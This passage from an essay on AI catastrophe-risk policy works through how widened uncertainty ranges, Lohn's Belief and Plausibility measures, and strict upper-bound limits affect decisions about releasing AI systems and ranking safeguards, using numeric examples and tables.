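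A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. The reader also thought that a policy should work well if the risk turns out to be high.

A decision not to act also rests on an estimate. Suppose a restriction would halve the annual risk of a catastrophe that is 10,000 times as costly as the restriction. If average costs and benefits are compared, the restriction is worthwhile when the mean risk is above 2 in 10,000. A government that rejects it on those grounds is assuming a lower mean, even if it never states one. For the estimate of 1 in 100,000 with an error factor of 10, the mean is 0.27 in 10,000 as stated, which is too low to justify the restriction, and 4.4 in 10,000 with k = 2, which is high enough. A government that doesn't choose k still has to decide whether to impose the restriction.

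Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation and compare it to Pascal's wager, because a large enough harm can make even an invented probability justify drastic measures. They could also reply that a government needs a better reason to restrict people than to leave them alone. That is a serious argument about political legitimacy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is below 2 in 10,000.

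### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. He gives the example of a person who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which he calls the *Belief*. At least two sides have none, so the chance of rolling a star is at most 4/6, which he calls the *Plausibility*. A person who judges by the sides she has seen would put the probability at 1/3.

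For a catastrophe, an expert divides a total of 1 into the strength of the evidence for it (C), the strength of the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I, which equals 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn shows that two experts can both report a probability of 25 percent and mean very different things. He also constructs hypothetical figures that would give the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study the same Belief, despite their very different probabilities.

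| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Sceptical group (hypothetical) | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| Concerned group (hypothetical) | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.9% |

If the last two rows were right, the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked the groups these questions, so Lohn doesn't claim that the rows are right. He suspects from the groups' arguments that their Beliefs did differ.

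The first expert's Belief and Plausibility both equal her probability, so the gap between them is zero and no inflation factor could widen it into the second expert's answer. The 99.7 percent figure is also not an upper bound in the sense of a 95th percentile, and Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always work even as limits on a probability.

His method has a counterpart to widening. An analyst who considers an expert only 30 percent reliable multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. This leaves the probability unchanged, much as widening leaves the median unchanged. With the superforecasters' 0.38 percent read as C = 0.0038 and N = 0.9962, the discount gives a Belief of 0.11 percent and a Plausibility of 70 percent. But the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million also gets a Plausibility of 70 percent, because almost all of that figure is the share assigned to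 ignorance. An estimate could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 on Plausibility only if the analyst considered its source at least 99.99 percent reliable.

A regulator who compared Plausibility with the limit would therefore reject almost every system. If the regulator used Belief instead, it could approve a system that nobody had studied, because complete ignorance gives a Belief of zero.

The probability in the second row also depends on how the formula divides ignorance. It uses the same proportion as the evidence, so a tiny amount of evidence determines the whole answer. If it divided ignorance equally, the first expert's probability would still be 25 percent, but the second's would be 49.9 percent.

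Combining experts' estimates adds another choice. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent and their Plausibility is 100 percent. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and accepts that experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities.

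He still objects to probability distributions because they impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify. That is a fair criticism of the normal curve used to calculate the widened means and exceedance probabilities. His two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, would also help an analyst who still uses ranges, because the answers could show whether 25 percent reflects a great deal of evidence or almost none.

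### Uncertainty as a reason to refuse

Supporters of strict limits think that a developer who cannot show that the risk is low should not proceed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) offer some support for parts of this view, though they don't argue that such a developer should stop. They write that enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates. At their workshop of 22 experts, some participants thought that developers should have to produce at least baseline risk models, which outside evaluators could then challenge. Participants also noted that many current methods cover only some possible scenarios, so their results may be lower bounds on the total risk.

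The best argument for refusal is that a catastrophe may be permanent, whereas a company that delays a system can still release it next year if the evidence improves. Koessler and colleagues likewise favor larger safety margins for irreversible harm. They cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which the acceptable annual probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100. Extending the rule to eight billion deaths, which it was never meant to cover, would give a limit of about 1 in 10^23, and no safety argument for AI could be reliable enough to support that figure.

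Most published estimates of AI risk exceed even the much looser limit of 1 in 10,000, so a strict upper-bound test would amount to a general ban. Some supporters may want a ban. But a test that every system fails doesn't reward developers for better safeguards, and the test should at least specify what evidence would be enough to pass.

A decision not to release a system also depends on an estimate of what the system would have done. Suppose it would lower the annual risk of some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic, by 1 in 1,000. If its own risk has a central estimate of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10, the mean is 0.44 in 1,000 with k = 2, so releasing the system lowers the total risk. With k = 3, the mean is 6.1 in 1,000, so releasing it raises the total risk.

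Supporters of strict limits can reasonably reply that the benefit is just as uncertain and that the company claiming it expects to profit. But if an analyst treats the claimed benefit as a median and widens the uncertainty around it by the same rule, the mean benefit rises too, so greater uncertainty does not automatically favor refusal.

### Decisions that widened ranges can still support

Ranking safeguards requires less precision than enforcing a limit. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree about the amount of damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. Widening preserves the order when each safeguard divides the odds of catastrophe by a fixed factor. For an annual estimate of 1 in 1,000 with an error factor of 10, the upper bounds are:

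| k | No safeguard | Odds divided by 3 | Odds divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.34% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 91% | 78% | 51% |

Dividing the odds by 10 is better for every k, and also for the median and the mean. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The division lowers the upper bound by 0.9 percentage points with k = 1 and by 41 points with k = 3.

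Widening the range can change which safeguard lowers the mean risk more, if the safeguards work in different circumstances. Suppose one safeguard halves the annual risk at any level, while another, perhaps a dependable way to shut the system down, caps it at 1 percent. With k = 1, halving does better, reducing the mean from 0.26 to 0.13 percent, compared with 0.21 percent for the cap. With k = 2, the cap does better, reducing the mean from 2.0 to 0.33 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for halving. Someone who doubts the stated range therefore has a reason to choose the cap.

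Widened ranges can also help researchers decide what to study. Suppose a risk of 1 in 100,000 is the product of two independent quantities with error factors of 10 and 3. Their combined error factor is about 13, and k = 2 raises it to about 164, which puts the upper bound at 16 in 10,000. If researchers could measure the less certain quantity exactly, the upper bound would fall to 0.9 in 10,000, just within the limit. Measuring the other quantity exactly would lower the bound only to 10 in 10,000.

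Real inputs are seldom independent. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated, so a simple risk model may be easier to defend than a detailed one. An analyst can still vary one input at a time to see which ones change the result. For some inputs, researchers can then run experiments, such as trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices complete a hacking task.

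Finally, even a rough range can show that a developer claiming to meet a limit has almost no margin. Suppose a developer reports an annual risk of 1 in 12,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the estimate has an error factor of only 2, the break-even k is about 0.26, so the range crosses the limit even without widening. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes the central estimate, the range and the limit. If a company rates its risk as "low" and accepts anything up to "moderate", outsiders cannot tell how much overconfidence its safety margin would cover.
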